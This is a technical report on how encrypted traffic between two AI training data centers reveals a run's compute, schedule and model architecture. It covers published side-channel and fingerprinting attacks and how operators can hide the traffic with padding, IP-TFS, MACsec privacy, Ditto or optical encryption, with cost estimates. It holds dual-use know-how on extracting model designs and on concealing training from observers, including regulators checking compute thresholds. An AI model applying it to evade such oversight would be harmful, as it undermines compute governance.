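For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the input and about four when the software computes the gradient. Suppose that chip purchases or electricity use suggest that the example's two sites together perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would achieve this at 40% of their peak speed. One 10-second step then takes 10²⁰ operations, and

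10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 42 million tokens per step.

In 30 days, the run would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations and process 10.8 trillion tokens.

The accuracy of the token figure depends on the accuracy of the parameter count. If the model has 200 billion parameters instead of 400 billion, the same computation covers 21.6 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses the active parameters. With 30 billion active parameters, the result would be 144 trillion tokens, so much text that the observer should doubt one of the assumptions.

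The number of operations, by contrast, is the computing power multiplied by the time, so it does not depend on the size of the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a run has passed a computation threshold could therefore skip estimating the parameter count and use the traffic only to establish when training started and whether it was interrupted. Neither figure indicates how good the model has become. The developer judges that by the loss and by tests, which do not affect the traffic if the schedule has a fixed interval.

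### Adaptive and asynchronous schedules

The period is harder to measure when the interval changes during the run. In the AutoLoCo test, the interval grew from 500 steps to 750 in five stages, so a periodogram of the whole run would show a group of overlapping peaks. The observer can instead calculate a separate periodogram for each short section of the recording, as Liu and colleagues do, but this gives a less precise period for each section. A change-point method with a 10% threshold would detect only the first of the five increases, because the later ones were between 7% and 9%.

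The changes also give some information about progress. Rounds that keep getting longer suggest that the learning rate is falling. In the test by He and colleagues, however, the interval stopped growing after 32% of the steps. An observer who saw only the constant intervals after that point could not have told whether the run was a third complete or nearly finished.

The Quadratic Synchronization Rule would be more revealing, because it ties the interval to the inverse square of the learning rate. If the rounds became four times as long between day 40 and day 60, the learning rate must have halved. If the developer lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, the remaining training time has also halved, from 40 days to 20, and the run should end on day 80. This is one of the few ways timing could reveal the planned length of a run, and it works only if the observer knows the developer's synchronization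 rule and learning-rate schedule.

Asynchronous training blurs the short periods most. Because of the grace window in Decoupled DiLoCo, the bursts don't leave at exact multiples of the step duration. If each one leaves at a random moment within a window of D seconds, the peak at frequency f shrinks by a factor of

|sin(πfD) ÷ (πfD)|.

A 10-second window removes the peak at the step rate but weakens a 240-second peak by less than 1%. A 5-second window leaves the step peak at 64% of its strength. An operator who deliberately adds random delays relies on the same effect. The learners' small reports would still be regular, though, because they don't wait for the window.

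Asynchronous training also makes an interruption in the traffic a less reliable sign that the run has stopped. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated training on 300,000 chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The system was training 81% of the time with one learner, 97% with two and 100% with eight, because the other learners continued when one failed. If the example had one learner at each site, a failure at one site would stop the exchange of fragments while the other site went on training. An observer who took the gap in traffic for a pause in the run would count too few steps.

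## Recognizing the architecture from traffic

A 400-billion-parameter model with 60 wide layers and one with 200 narrow layers would both send 800 GB per round, so an observer has to look for differences within an exchange to learn about the design. Researchers have measured the separate pieces of an update to work out a model's layers one at a time. They have also trained classifiers to recognize a type of model from the general pattern of its traffic. Both methods work on small models in the laboratory, under conditions that would mostly be absent on a link between two frontier data centers.

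### Finding the layers in the traffic

The layer-by-layer method, which Dai and colleagues presented at SecureComm 2023, relies on software that sends one layer's gradient while it computes the next. The traffic then contains one piece per layer, starting with the last layer.

A neuron, the basic unit of a layer, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias. MXNet, the training software in these experiments, keeps a layer's weights in one tensor and its biases in another, and sends them one after the other. Since each neuron has exactly one bias, the size of the bias tensor gives the number of neurons in the layer.

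The observer has to find where each tensor ends. Dai and colleagues used two signs. The sending machine transmits a series of empty packets between layers, and a shorter series between the weights and the biases. It also sends a 34-byte request for the updated version after each tensor. The last packet of a tensor is usually not full, so the researchers ignored any series of empty packets that followed a full one. Pauses between packets are unreliable signs, because a single step can contain about 15,000 gaps shorter than 20 milliseconds.

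MXNet can also group several layers before sending them, which hides the boundaries between layers. But it sends each layer separately for about the first two steps of a run, and the researchers analyzed only those steps. An observer who began recording an hour into the run would miss them.

The second layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition model, shows how the calculation works. This is a convolutional layer, which moves small filters across an image and has one bias per filter. The layer has 192 filters, each covering 5 × 5 points, and the layer before it has 64. At 4 bytes per number, an observer would record 768 bytes of biases and 1,228,800 bytes of weights. The number of filters is

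768 ÷ 4 = 192.

Each filter has one weight for every point it covers in each of the 64 outputs of the previous layer. The observer can therefore calculate the filter's area:

1,228,800 ÷ 4 = 307,200 weights

307,200 ÷ (64 × 192) = 25 = 5 × 5.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so the same division gives 1, and an observer could often distinguish the two types of layer. The method would fail for convolutional layers whose filters cover a single point, which also give 1, and for the first fully connected layer after a convolutional one, which would look like a convolutional layer with very large filters.

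### Power readings from inside the server

Dai and colleagues identified the layer types from power consumption instead. They assumed the attacker could run a program on the same physical server as the training job, as another customer of a cloud provider might. Linux let ordinary users read the power consumption of the processor and memory, and the program did so 20,000 times a second.

Memory power peaks when the software loads the next layer. The researchers used these peaks to locate the boundaries between layers with an average error of 2.45 milliseconds, about 1.5% of the time a layer takes. A convolutional layer ran about 200 to 600 times as long as a fully connected layer with the same number of parameters, so the two types were easy to tell apart. The best classifier was right 97.7% of the time.

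Its accuracy rose to 99.8% on recordings from five other models. But 97% of the layer recordings in this test came from convolutional layers, so a program that always answered "convolutional" would have scored 97%.

The power readings also helped identify activation functions, the simple operations that a model applies to the output of a layer. This worked for most of the models but often failed for the VGG family, whose activation functions finish so quickly that the program sometimes got only two readings.

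Someone who taps the fiber between two data centers has no such readings. They could still try to recover the tensor sizes and use them to work out the numbers of neurons and filters, but they would have to guess the activation functions.

### How accurate the reconstruction was

For the experiments, Dai and colleagues trained 20 models on the same three desktop computers as in their timing measurements, using CPUs, not GPUs. They grouped the errors in their size estimates by tensor size.

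| Largest tensor in the group | Average error |
|---|---|
| 500 bytes | 70% |
| 50 megabytes | 1.5% |
| 101 megabytes | 0.00006% |
| 151 megabytes | 0.00003% |

The size estimates for large tensors were probably so accurate because the method miscounts by only a small number of bytes. In one case, it estimated a 64-byte tensor at 105 bytes. The same 41-byte error would be 0.00004% of a 100-megabyte tensor. Errors on small tensors still matter because the method infers the number of neurons from the biases, which take up little space.

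To correct such errors, the researchers assumed that sizes are usually multiples of 64, so that 105 would become 64 or 128. Designers often choose such sizes, but not always. In a model with ten fully connected layers, the method correctly found eight layers of 4,096 neurons, but it estimated the last two at 1,984 and 1,024 neurons when they had 2,000 and 1,000. With two candidate sizes for each layer, an attacker would have up to 1,024 versions of this model to try.

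For AlexNet, the method found the right number of filters in all five convolutional layers but the wrong filter size in the first two. For the layer in the example, which is one of those two, it reported 3 × 3 instead of 5 × 5. A 3 × 3 filter has 36% as many weights, so the error for that layer was probably much larger than the 1.5% average. The method also reported 121 neurons in the final layer instead of 100.

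Dai and colleagues restrict the method to sequential models, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. They could not recover how layers connect when a model has branches or shortcuts. That excludes the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because it has a shortcut around each of its main blocks. But an observer who assumes the model is a transformer doesn't have to work out how its layers connect. The sizes of its tensors alone would reveal much of the rest of the design.

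### Fingerprinting and how to read its scores

A fingerprinting classifier doesn't need to find the boundaries between layers. Researchers usually report its performance as an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the classifier's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier that finds every case but is wrong in 15% of its detections has a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

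When judging a classifier, the type of test matters as much as the score. In a closed-world test, all the traffic comes from types of model that the classifier has learned. In an open-world test, as on a real network, some of the traffic comes from other types of model or other programs, which the classifier should label as unfamiliar.

### A small study and a larger one

In the earliest of three related studies, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (June 2025), Shuvo and Hossain tried to distinguish convolutional networks from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The federated participants and their server all ran on one computer, so the traffic never crossed a real network.

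Shuvo and Hossain trained three classifiers on 16 recordings, eight of each type, and tested them on 23 others. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified all 23 correctly. The other two classifiers each made one mistake, for an accuracy of 95.7%. With so few recordings, a classifier whose true accuracy was 88% would get all 23 right about one time in 20. Shuvo and Hossain write that the small data set probably made their classifiers fit its particular patterns too closely.

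The classifiers may have learned to recognize the task instead of the architecture, because the convolutional networks trained on pictures and the recurrent networks trained on a record of sunspots.

Shuvo and colleagues made the test more realistic in FLARE. A small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook trained models over Wi-Fi while the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic at the access point. The models included several convolutional and recurrent designs, and the data was more varied. But the convolutional models still trained on images and the recurrent ones on sequences, so the classifier could have relied on differences between the tasks rather than between the architectures.

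FLARE applies two random forests to each stretch of traffic. One uses general statistics, such as the number of packets per second, and the other uses details such as the distribution of packet sizes. A third classifier combines their outputs.

| Type of model | F1, closed world | F1, open world |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Recurrent | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In the open-world test, the classifier found all the convolutional models, but about 15% of its convolutional detections were wrong. It raised no false alarms for recurrent models but missed about a fifth of them. In one version of the system, the general statistics alone scored 0.93 and 0.92 in the open-world test, slightly better than the two kinds of evidence combined.

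The scores also depended on how much traffic the classifier examined at a time. They rose as the window grew from one minute to four, stayed about the same up to seven minutes and then declined. Shuvo and colleagues explain that longer windows include idle periods and several rounds, so distinctive features average out. The best window length would probably differ for a system with longer or shorter rounds.

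FLARE was much worse at telling apart models of the same type than models of different types. In a plot of the recordings by their traffic features, convolutional and recurrent models formed separate clusters, but ResNet and DenseNet, which are both convolutional, were harder to tell apart.

The researchers worry mainly that an attacker could use knowledge of the architecture to plan a further attack. In one test, they cut a participant's bandwidth by two thirds. Training took 109% longer to reach its target accuracy when they tailored the attack to the model's convolutional architecture, but only 0.1% longer when they mistook the model for a recurrent one.

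### Fingerprinting from 5G scheduling records

FLINT, which appeared in July 2026, uses even less information. Shuvo and colleagues built a small 5G network in which three devices trained models together. A 5G base station encrypts its users' data but broadcasts its scheduling decisions unencrypted. Each broadcast contains a temporary identifier for the device, the direction of the transfer, the amount of data and the share of radio capacity. The researchers collected these broadcasts with a radio receiver, without capturing any packets.

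They had to prepare the data before classifying it. The network gives a device a new identifier whenever it reconnects, so they matched identifiers to devices by their timing. In a 10-minute test, they correctly matched eight identifiers to three devices. They also used the pattern of the surrounding rounds to fill gaps where the receiver had missed records.

Small convolutional, recurrent and transformer models can have similar numbers of parameters and therefore send similar amounts of data, so volume alone was not enough to identify the architecture. But the models need different amounts of computation, which changes the pause between receiving the common model and returning an update. FLINT therefore uses the timing of the rounds, how activity is spread over short and long time scales, and how one round differs from the next.

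With five-minute windows, FLINT reached a macro F1 of 0.93. Simple statistics like those in FLARE scored 0.83 on the same records, or 0.88 after the researchers filled the gaps. The rhythm of the rounds was the most informative single feature, scoring 0.91 alone. FLINT recognized recurrent models almost perfectly, and most of its mistakes came from confusing convolutional models and transformers.

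These are closed-world results. They may also be somewhat too high, because FLINT treats each five-minute window as a separate example. If windows from one training session were in both the classifier's training and test data, the classifier could have recognized the session rather than the architecture.

FLINT performed poorly in the open-world test. The researchers set it to reject any window it classified with confidence below a threshold, chosen to keep about 90% of the familiar traffic. It rejected only 11.1% of the unfamiliar traffic and assigned the rest to one of the three known types, so it did little better than rejecting a tenth of all windows at random. An observer who uses such a classifier on an unknown link will therefore usually get one of the known types, even when the traffic has nothing to do with training.

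### From small models to a frontier run

These classifiers are of little use on a frontier link, because an observer can already assume that a large language model is a transformer. If 99 out of 100 such models are transformers, always guessing "transformer" is right 99% of the time, which is hard for any classifier to improve on. A rival would want to know the number of layers, their width and whether the model uses experts. FLARE's difficulty with ResNet and DenseNet suggests that these finer distinctions are much harder to make.

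An attacker would lack labelled examples of training traffic. Anyone can load a website a thousand times and record its traffic, but few can train several frontier-size models across two sites to record theirs. A classifier trained on traffic from small models might not recognize large ones, and the chips, software and link between the sites would also affect the traffic. Simulating the traffic could be cheaper, but the attacker would have to guess the operator's configuration.

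In the most successful traffic analysis of large runs, Jiang and colleagues worked out how operators had divided training jobs among their chips. This reveals how an operator runs a model, but not the model's architecture. From one minute of network records, their software correctly separated 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it determined whether each pair of communicating GPUs was exchanging gradients or passing data from one group of layers to the next. It distinguished the two by message size, since a pair that passes data between layers sends messages of one size, while a pair that exchanges gradients sends several sizes. Like the team's timeline reconstruction, this method requires separate records for each machine.

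Layer-by-layer reconstruction faces different obstacles. Suppose the running example is a transformer with 129 layers and a width of 16,000, meaning that it represents each token by 16,000 numbers. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts four square matrices, each as wide as the model, in each attention block, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Here, each matrix has 16,000 × 16,000 = 256 million parameters and takes up 0.512 GB. If the rest of the layer consists of two matrices, each four times as large as an attention matrix, the whole layer has 3.07 billion parameters and takes up 6.1 GB.

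If the sites synchronize at every step, an observer might be able to count these layers. The software spends about two thirds of a 10-second step computing the gradient, or about 52 milliseconds per layer. The link can carry a layer's gradient in 31 milliseconds and would then be idle for 21 milliseconds before the next one is ready. But software often splits a batch into portions, adds up their gradients and sends only the total. With two portions, the layer gradients of the second would be ready every 26 milliseconds, faster than the link could carry them, so the observer would see one continuous burst.

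With H = 24, there is no such sequence, because the software can calculate the outer gradient for every layer as soon as the last local step ends. The observer would see boundaries between layers only if the software paused between them for some other reason.

Training software also commonly groups gradients into larger units, called buckets, before sending them. If all the buckets are the same size, an observer can learn nothing about the tensors inside from their sizes. In the simulations by Long and colleagues, the data-parallel transfers of large models were equal in size.

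The signs Dai and colleagues used would be hard to find on such a link in any case. Their recordings show one machine sending one tensor after another to a server. In a large run, thousands of chips may send parts of the same tensors at the same time, or each site may combine its gradients before anything crosses the link. Empty packets and small requests from many connections would mix in the tunnel, and the observer couldn't tell which tensor each one belonged to.

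### What fragment sizes could still reveal

Encrypted traffic could still reveal some information about the architecture. The clues below are inferred from published training methods, and nobody appears to have tested them on recorded traffic.

Fragment sizes may be the best clue when the software streams the model without pacing. Suppose the software divides the example's 129 layers into 24 fragments of whole layers, as Streaming DiLoCo does. Fifteen fragments would have five layers and nine would have six, leaving aside the embedding table.

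| Content of the fragments (calculated) | Fragment sizes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 30.7 and 36.9 GB | 6.1 GB, one layer |
| Separate tensors | 32.8 and 33.3 GB | 0.5 GB, one attention matrix |

An observer who recorded the two sizes in the first row could guess that they differ by one layer. Each of the 15 smaller fragments is five times as large as this difference and each of the 9 larger ones is six times as large, so the model has 15 × 5 + 9 × 6 = 129 layers. The observer doesn't need to know how many bytes each parameter takes, because that scales all the sizes equally.

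The method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* makes the fragments much more even in size, because it divides the model into separate tensors. In the example, half of the fragments would still be about 1.5% larger than the others, because each contains one more attention matrix. An observer could measure this difference on a quiet link, since encryption adds nearly the same percentage to every fragment. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 0.512 GB difference is 256 million parameters. The matrix is square, so the model's width is the square root of that number, 16,000. If the observer wrongly assumed 4 bytes per parameter, the estimate would be about 11,300.

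In many real models, some attention matrices are smaller than others, and the software can use the smaller ones to make the fragments even closer in size. The observer also has to know how the software forms its fragments, and pacing the traffic would hide individual fragment sizes completely.

The observer could probably notice if the developer changed the fragment layout during a run. Switching from whole layers to separate tensors would make the fragments more similar in size but leave the total at 800 GB per round. A new model would usually change the total as well.

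### Signs of a mixture-of-experts model

Traffic may not reveal a mixture-of-experts design, because under ordinary DiLoCo such a model produces the same volume of traffic as a dense model of the same size. The synchronization schedule doesn't distinguish them either, since the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used the same 24 fragments and the same interval for both.

The design could become visible if the operator divides the experts between sites. FoMoE, a system by Sani and colleagues, does this to reduce traffic and memory use. Each site holds only some of the experts, and a token skips any chosen expert that its site doesn't hold, so no tokens have to cross the link. With M sites and each expert held at O of them, each site trains and sends only O/M of the expert parameters. In the researchers' tests, FoMoE reduced communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with other low-communication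 methods.

FoMoE can also assign experts to sites at random and reassign them after a set number of rounds. A site that takes over an expert needs its current parameters, which could give the traffic an unusual rhythm. Suppose that in the version of the running example with 20 billion shared parameters and 380 billion in experts, each of the two sites holds half of the experts. No expert is at both sites, so in an ordinary round the sites would need to exchange only the shared parameters, or 40 GB. If they swapped half of their experts every tenth round, they would send an extra 190 GB in each direction in that round.

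A dense model has no experts to move, so it would not produce this pattern by itself. Regular backups could look similar, but they usually send most data in one direction. The pattern would disappear if the sites sent all their expert parameters to a central server in every round, because a reassignment would then add little or no traffic.

A lasting imbalance in the traffic between two sites would also suggest that each site trains only part of the model. Two sites that train a dense model normally send equal amounts, whereas a machine using Zhang and colleagues' method sends much less than it receives. Before drawing that conclusion, an observer would have to rule out other one-way traffic on the link.

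If the sites sent tokens to each other's experts, the observer could also estimate how many layers have experts. At four exchanges per layer, 240 exchanges in one step would suggest 60 such layers. The amount of data might also vary from step to step, because the router selects experts anew for each token. *HybridEP* would produce a different pattern, since it can move experts instead of tokens. Its calculations assume that all experts are the same size. If that is true of the real model, many transfers of one size could indicate how large an expert is, though the observer would probably underestimate this because HybridEP compresses the experts it moves.

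## Padding and constant-rate links

An observer can infer a run's size, rhythm or design only if the traffic on the link changes with the training. The operator can prevent this by constantly sending packets of equal size at equal intervals, filling them with meaningless bytes when there is no training data to send. After encryption, both kinds of packet look like random data. *Traffic Flow Security*, a technical paper from the encryption device maker Senetas, compares such a link to an endless train of identical boxcars, where a person beside the track can't tell which are loaded and which are empty.

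*NetShaper* (2023), a paper on hiding traffic patterns, describes padding a link to a constant rate as secure but says it uses a lot of bandwidth. On a training link, padding can make up anywhere from a third of the traffic to nearly all of it.

### IP-TFS: a constant rate inside an IPsec tunnel

IPsec has long let a gateway pad its packets, but the old method puts only one original packet in each outer packet. If every outer packet is 1,500 bytes long, a 40-byte packet needs about 1,400 bytes of padding. *RFC 9347* (Hopps) defines an extension called IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS) that avoids most of this waste.

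The operator chooses a packet size and a bandwidth for the tunnel, which together determine the sending rate:

packets per second = bandwidth ÷ packet size.

A 40 Gb/s tunnel with 9,000-byte packets sends 555,556 packets per second, or one every 1.8 microseconds. The gateway treats the waiting traffic as one string of bytes and cuts it to fit the outer packets. In Hopps's example, each outer packet has room for 1,400 bytes, and five packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes are waiting.

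1. The first outer packet takes the first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second.
2. The next one takes the remaining 100 bytes, both small packets and the first 1,000 bytes of the large one.
3. Another 1,400 bytes of the large packet fill the third.
4. The fourth takes the last 600 bytes and 800 bytes of padding.

If no data is waiting when a packet is due, the gateway sends one that contains only padding. A short encrypted header marks where the next original packet begins, so the receiver can resume there after a packet is lost.

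The tunnel adds 58 bytes to each outer packet, which is 4.02% of the data carried with 1,500-byte packets and 0.65% with 9,000-byte packets. Packing also delays the data by up to about 7 microseconds on a 10 Gb/s line, which is negligible on a link that light takes more than 5 milliseconds to cross.

IP-TFS has two modes. In the first, the rate never changes. Hopps allows this mode only if the user controls the entire path, because a tunnel that never slows down can crowd out other people's traffic. The purpose-built link in the running example meets this condition.

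The second mode is for shared networks. The gateway lowers its rate when packets are lost and raises it again when the congestion clears, so an observer can see the rate change. Hopps considers this harmless as long as the hidden traffic doesn't cause the congestion. If the tunnel's packets pass through a router that also handles the training data on its way to the gateway, each burst could congest the router and slow the tunnel, and the observer would again see the rhythm of the run.

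Free software does not yet provide the constant rate. According to *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, part of the documentation for the IPsec tunnel program strongSwan, Linux has been able to combine and split packets in this way since version 6.14, but it doesn't send at a constant rate or pad smaller packets. The description of the Linux code quoted in Klassert's *Add IP-TFS mode to xfrm* (2024) confirms that it sends on demand. Because strongSwan still calls the setting "iptfs" and automatically falls back to an ordinary tunnel if the other gateway doesn't support it, an operator could easily switch it on and wrongly believe that the link was hiding its load.

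### MAC Privacy protection: the same idea for MACsec

MACsec received a similar extension, MAC Privacy protection, on August 18, 2023, according to IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk* (2023). Before encryption, the sending device places one or more complete Ethernet frames, including their addresses, inside a larger frame. An observer sees only the size of the larger frame and the addresses of the two devices exchanging it.

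*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes two ways to send these larger frames. The device sends a privacy frame with little delay and may pad it to a rounded size. This hides the original addresses and obscures the size, but it can't hide a synchronization schedule because the timing still follows the load. A privacy channel can hide the schedule because it sends frames of one fixed size at regular intervals. The device packs, splits and pads the data to fit, much as an IP-TFS gateway does.

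The device uses the priority label on each original frame to decide which method to apply or whether to leave the frame unprotected. An operator therefore has to check the labels on all its training traffic, because updates with a label that gives no protection would travel outside the channel, visible to the observer. Higher-priority traffic can also delay the channel's frames and disturb their regular spacing.

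Seaman, who chaired the group that wrote the amendment, warned that packing and padding add delay and consume bandwidth. He thought fixed-size frames at fixed intervals might suit links whose spare capacity would otherwise go unused. A dedicated link between two training sites is a good example, since nobody else can use the capacity when the run isn't sending data.

Support for the amendment is still limited. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux Kernel Module* describes a project to add it to Linux. The laboratory is also writing a generator of artificial test traffic because no open recordings of MAC Privacy traffic exist.

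### Filling the fiber at the optical layer

An operator that encrypts at the optical layer may get a constant stream without adding dummy packets, because optical transport equipment already fills its unused frames. Senetas makes the same point about SONET, an older optical system that sends one frame every 125 microseconds whether or not there is data to carry.

In the running example, optical encryption would hide the 1.6-terabit bursts without using more of the link's capacity, so the operator would pay only for the encryption.

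secunet's *SINA L2 Box S* lists some drawbacks. Few optical encryption systems have approval even for information at Germany's lowest classification level. Large organizations also often have separate teams for networks and cryptography, and a combined device makes it unclear who is responsible for what. Since secunet sells Ethernet encryptors, it has an interest in this comparison.

A more serious drawback for a training run is that the bursts remain visible in the router that feeds the optical device. An operator worried about compromised routers needs to create the constant rate closer to the training machines, with IP-TFS or a similar method.

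### Ditto: padding inside a network switch

*ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) showed that ordinary programmable switches can hide traffic patterns at 100 Gb/s. The system is designed for private links between an organization's sites and needs no changes to the computers that use them.

Ditto sends packets in a fixed, repeating sequence of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. When a real packet arrives, the switch pads it to the next larger size in the sequence, so an 800-byte packet gets 200 bytes of padding and waits for the 1,000-byte slot. Each slot has two queues, one for real packets and one that the switch keeps full of dummy packets. When a slot's turn comes, the switch sends a real packet if one is waiting and a dummy packet otherwise. The switch will drop a real packet rather than change the sequence.

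Meier and colleagues chose several sizes because ordinary Internet traffic contains many small packets, which would need a lot of padding if all packets had to be the same size. Their results depend heavily on this mix:

| Traffic in the test | Load carried almost without loss |
|---|---|
| Packets of one size | 90 Gb/s |
| Packet sizes spread evenly from 60 to 1,480 bytes | 70 Gb/s |
| Recorded Internet traffic | 60 Gb/s |

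A training run would probably come close to the first row, because it sends its updates in full-size packets. But receiving machines also return small acknowledgments, and Ditto cannot combine packets, so each acknowledgment would use up a full-size slot if the sequence had only one size. The operator could avoid this by including a small slot in the sequence.

In one of two tests of the protection, the researchers measured the gaps between packets at 11 loads from zero to 100 Gb/s. The distributions at different loads largely overlapped, and between 92% and 97% of the gaps were too similar for a recording device accurate to 3.2 nanoseconds to distinguish. Those percentages depend on the device's precision, and more precise devices exist, so the overlap is stronger evidence.

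In the second test, the researchers used a well-known fingerprinting attack to identify which of up to nine websites a user had loaded. The attack worked on unprotected traffic, but with Ditto it did no better than guessing. The researchers ran Ditto at only 500 megabits per second so that they could record the packets. They did not test training traffic, although a sequence that doesn't depend on the load should hide a synchronization burst just as well as a web page.

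Ditto uses a lot of switch capacity because every packet passes through the switch twice. Each protected 100 Gb/s link therefore needs at least one extra port to loop the packets back. At 90 Gb/s per link, covering the full burst rate of the running example would take 18 protected links and at least 18 loopback ports.

### What an operator could buy in 2026

Some encryptors are fast enough for a large training link, but those that clearly offer a constant rate are much slower. Senetas' constant-rate feature covers speeds from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second. Senetas' *CN Series Non-Proprietary Security Policy* limits the feature to the CN4000 and CN6000 series, so the company's 100-gigabit-per-second CN9000 series does not have it.

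Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes a 100 Gb/s device that the NSA has certified for top-secret data. Its features include "traffic flow security". Defense Advancement's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor* explains that the device provides this by protecting network headers, which would not hide when it sends data or how much. Viasat also offers an upgrade to "Enhanced" traffic flow security, but a buyer would need to ask whether that includes sending at a constant rate.

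secunet's *SINA L2 Box S Factsheet* advertises a feature that disguises traffic flow, and secunet's *Transfer large amounts of data quickly and securely* gives speeds of up to 100 Gb/s for connections between data centers. An operator would need to confirm that the fastest SINA L2 Box S model has the feature and can use it at full speed.

The fastest encryptor of this group, described in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series Enterprise Security Solutions*, handles 400 Gb/s in each direction, but the company doesn't mention traffic flow security there. The company's *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) gives a total of 1.6 Tb/s, counting both directions, for a chassis with two of these encryptor modules. The link in the running example would therefore need two full chassis at each end.

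| Equipment | Speed in each direction | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senetas CN4000 and CN6000 | up to 10 Gb/s | yes |
| Senetas CN9000 | 100 Gb/s | no |
| Viasat KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | unclear, protects headers |
| secunet SINA L2 Box S | up to 100 Gb/s | disguises traffic flow, details to confirm |
| TACLANE-ES400 | 400 Gb/s | not advertised |
| Linux with strongSwan | depends on the computer | no |
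| Ditto (research prototype) | 100 Gb/s | yes |

Optical encryption therefore looks more practical than any of these devices for an operator that wants to hide traffic at 1.6 terabits per second. The operator has more options at lower speeds, which is a reason to change the training schedule.

### What concealment costs in the running example

A constant-rate link has to be fast enough for the busiest moment that the training software cannot postpone. The lowest possible rate is

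data per exchange ÷ the longest time that training can wait for it.

With one synchronization every 24 steps, each site sends 800 GB in a 4-second burst. To hide the burst without slowing it down, the operator has to keep the link full at 1.6 terabits per second, although the run needs an average of only 26.7 Gb/s. More than 98% of the traffic would be dummy packets, with each site sending about 17 petabytes of them every day along with 288 terabytes of real data.

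The operator could choose a slower link and let the chips sit idle during each exchange. At 400 Gb/s the exchange would take 16 seconds, so a round would last 256 seconds instead of 244, about 5% longer. At 40 Gb/s the exchange would take 160 seconds and a round would last 400 seconds, which would slow training too much.

Hiding the streamed schedule adds much less overhead because training continues during the exchange. A fragment of 33.3 GB is due every 10 seconds. At a constant 40 Gb/s, it takes 6.7 seconds to send, and dummy packets fill the remaining third of the interval. The result takes another 6.7 seconds to come back, so the exchange takes 13.3 seconds in total, within the two steps, or 20 seconds, that the software allows.

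The link rate could not go much below 40 Gb/s. At 26.7 Gb/s, the average load, the two transfers would take exactly 20 seconds and leave no time for delays or packet headers. Even 40 Gb/s leaves only 6.7 seconds of slack, so an operator using Decoupled DiLoCo would have to shorten the grace window, which could otherwise last up to 10 seconds.

When the sites synchronize at every step, the average load is 640 Gb/s. In practice the link has to be faster than that, because the first part of each step produces no gradients. If the software computes the gradient during the last two thirds of the step, it has about 6.7 seconds to send 800 GB, which requires 960 Gb/s.

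| Schedule (calculated) | Mean real traffic | Constant rate | Dummy share | Dummy traffic per day, each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 640 Gb/s | 960 Gb/s | 33% | 3.5 petabytes |
| Every 24 steps, one burst | 26.7 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 98% | 17 petabytes |
| Streamed in 24 fragments | 26.7 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s | 33% | 144 terabytes |
| Streamed at 4 bits per parameter | 6.7 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 33% | 36 terabytes |

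The bandwidth needed for concealment depends more on the synchronization schedule than on the amount of real data. Synchronizing in one burst every 24 steps instead of at every step reduces the real traffic by a factor of 24 but increases the dummy traffic almost fivefold. Splitting the same data into fragments reduces the constant rate by a factor of 40.

A longer interval doesn't necessarily reduce the link capacity needed to hide a streamed run. With H = 500, 24 fragments and the same two-step allowance, each fragment would still have to travel out and back within 20 seconds. The link would need at least 26.7 Gb/s of capacity for an average load of 1.3 Gb/s, and 95% of its traffic would be dummy packets. To reduce that capacity, the operator would have to use smaller fragments or allow more time for each exchange.

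More equipment can also handle the lower rates. Five of the 10 Gb/s Senetas devices at each end, each set to 80% of its capacity, could send the 40 Gb/s stream. If the sites sent 4 bits per parameter, one pair of devices might be enough. At 9 Gb/s, an 8.3 GB fragment would take 7.4 seconds each way, not counting the devices' own overhead. A single Ditto link could also handle either stream.

The cost of the dummy traffic depends on how the operator obtains its capacity. An operator that owns its 1.6-terabit link has already paid for the unused capacity. An operator that leases capacity by the gigabit would have to rent 40 times as much to hide the bursts as to hide the fragments.

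With a slower constant rate, the training software also has to keep data in the servers' memory and send it at the gateway's pace. If the servers sent a fragment at 1.6 Tb/s, all of it would reach the gateway in a sixth of a second. By then, a 40 Gb/s gateway would have sent less than 1 GB and would need to store the other 32.5 GB. The default queue in strongSwan holds about 1 MB, so it would fill in 5 microseconds, and strongSwan drops packets once the queue is full.

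The streamed schedule leaves 13.3 Gb/s of the link unused, enough to send a 2,400 GB checkpoint in 24 minutes, so the operator could send one every hour in place of dummy packets. Recovery after a failure is harder to hide. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a returning learner has to receive the same amount of data within 24 steps, or 4 minutes, but the transfer would take 8 minutes even at the link's full 40 Gb/s. To hide recoveries as well as ordinary rounds, the operator would have to run the link at about 107 Gb/s all the time.

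### What a constant-rate link still reveals

An observer can still see that a constant-rate link connects two sites and how fast it is. If the operator switches on the constant stream on the first day of a run and switches it off on the last, the observer knows how long the run lasted. An increase from 40 to 80 Gb/s might mean a larger model, a shorter interval between synchronizations or a second run. The operator can avoid most of this by starting the stream well before training, leaving it on afterwards and changing the rate only on dates unrelated to the run.

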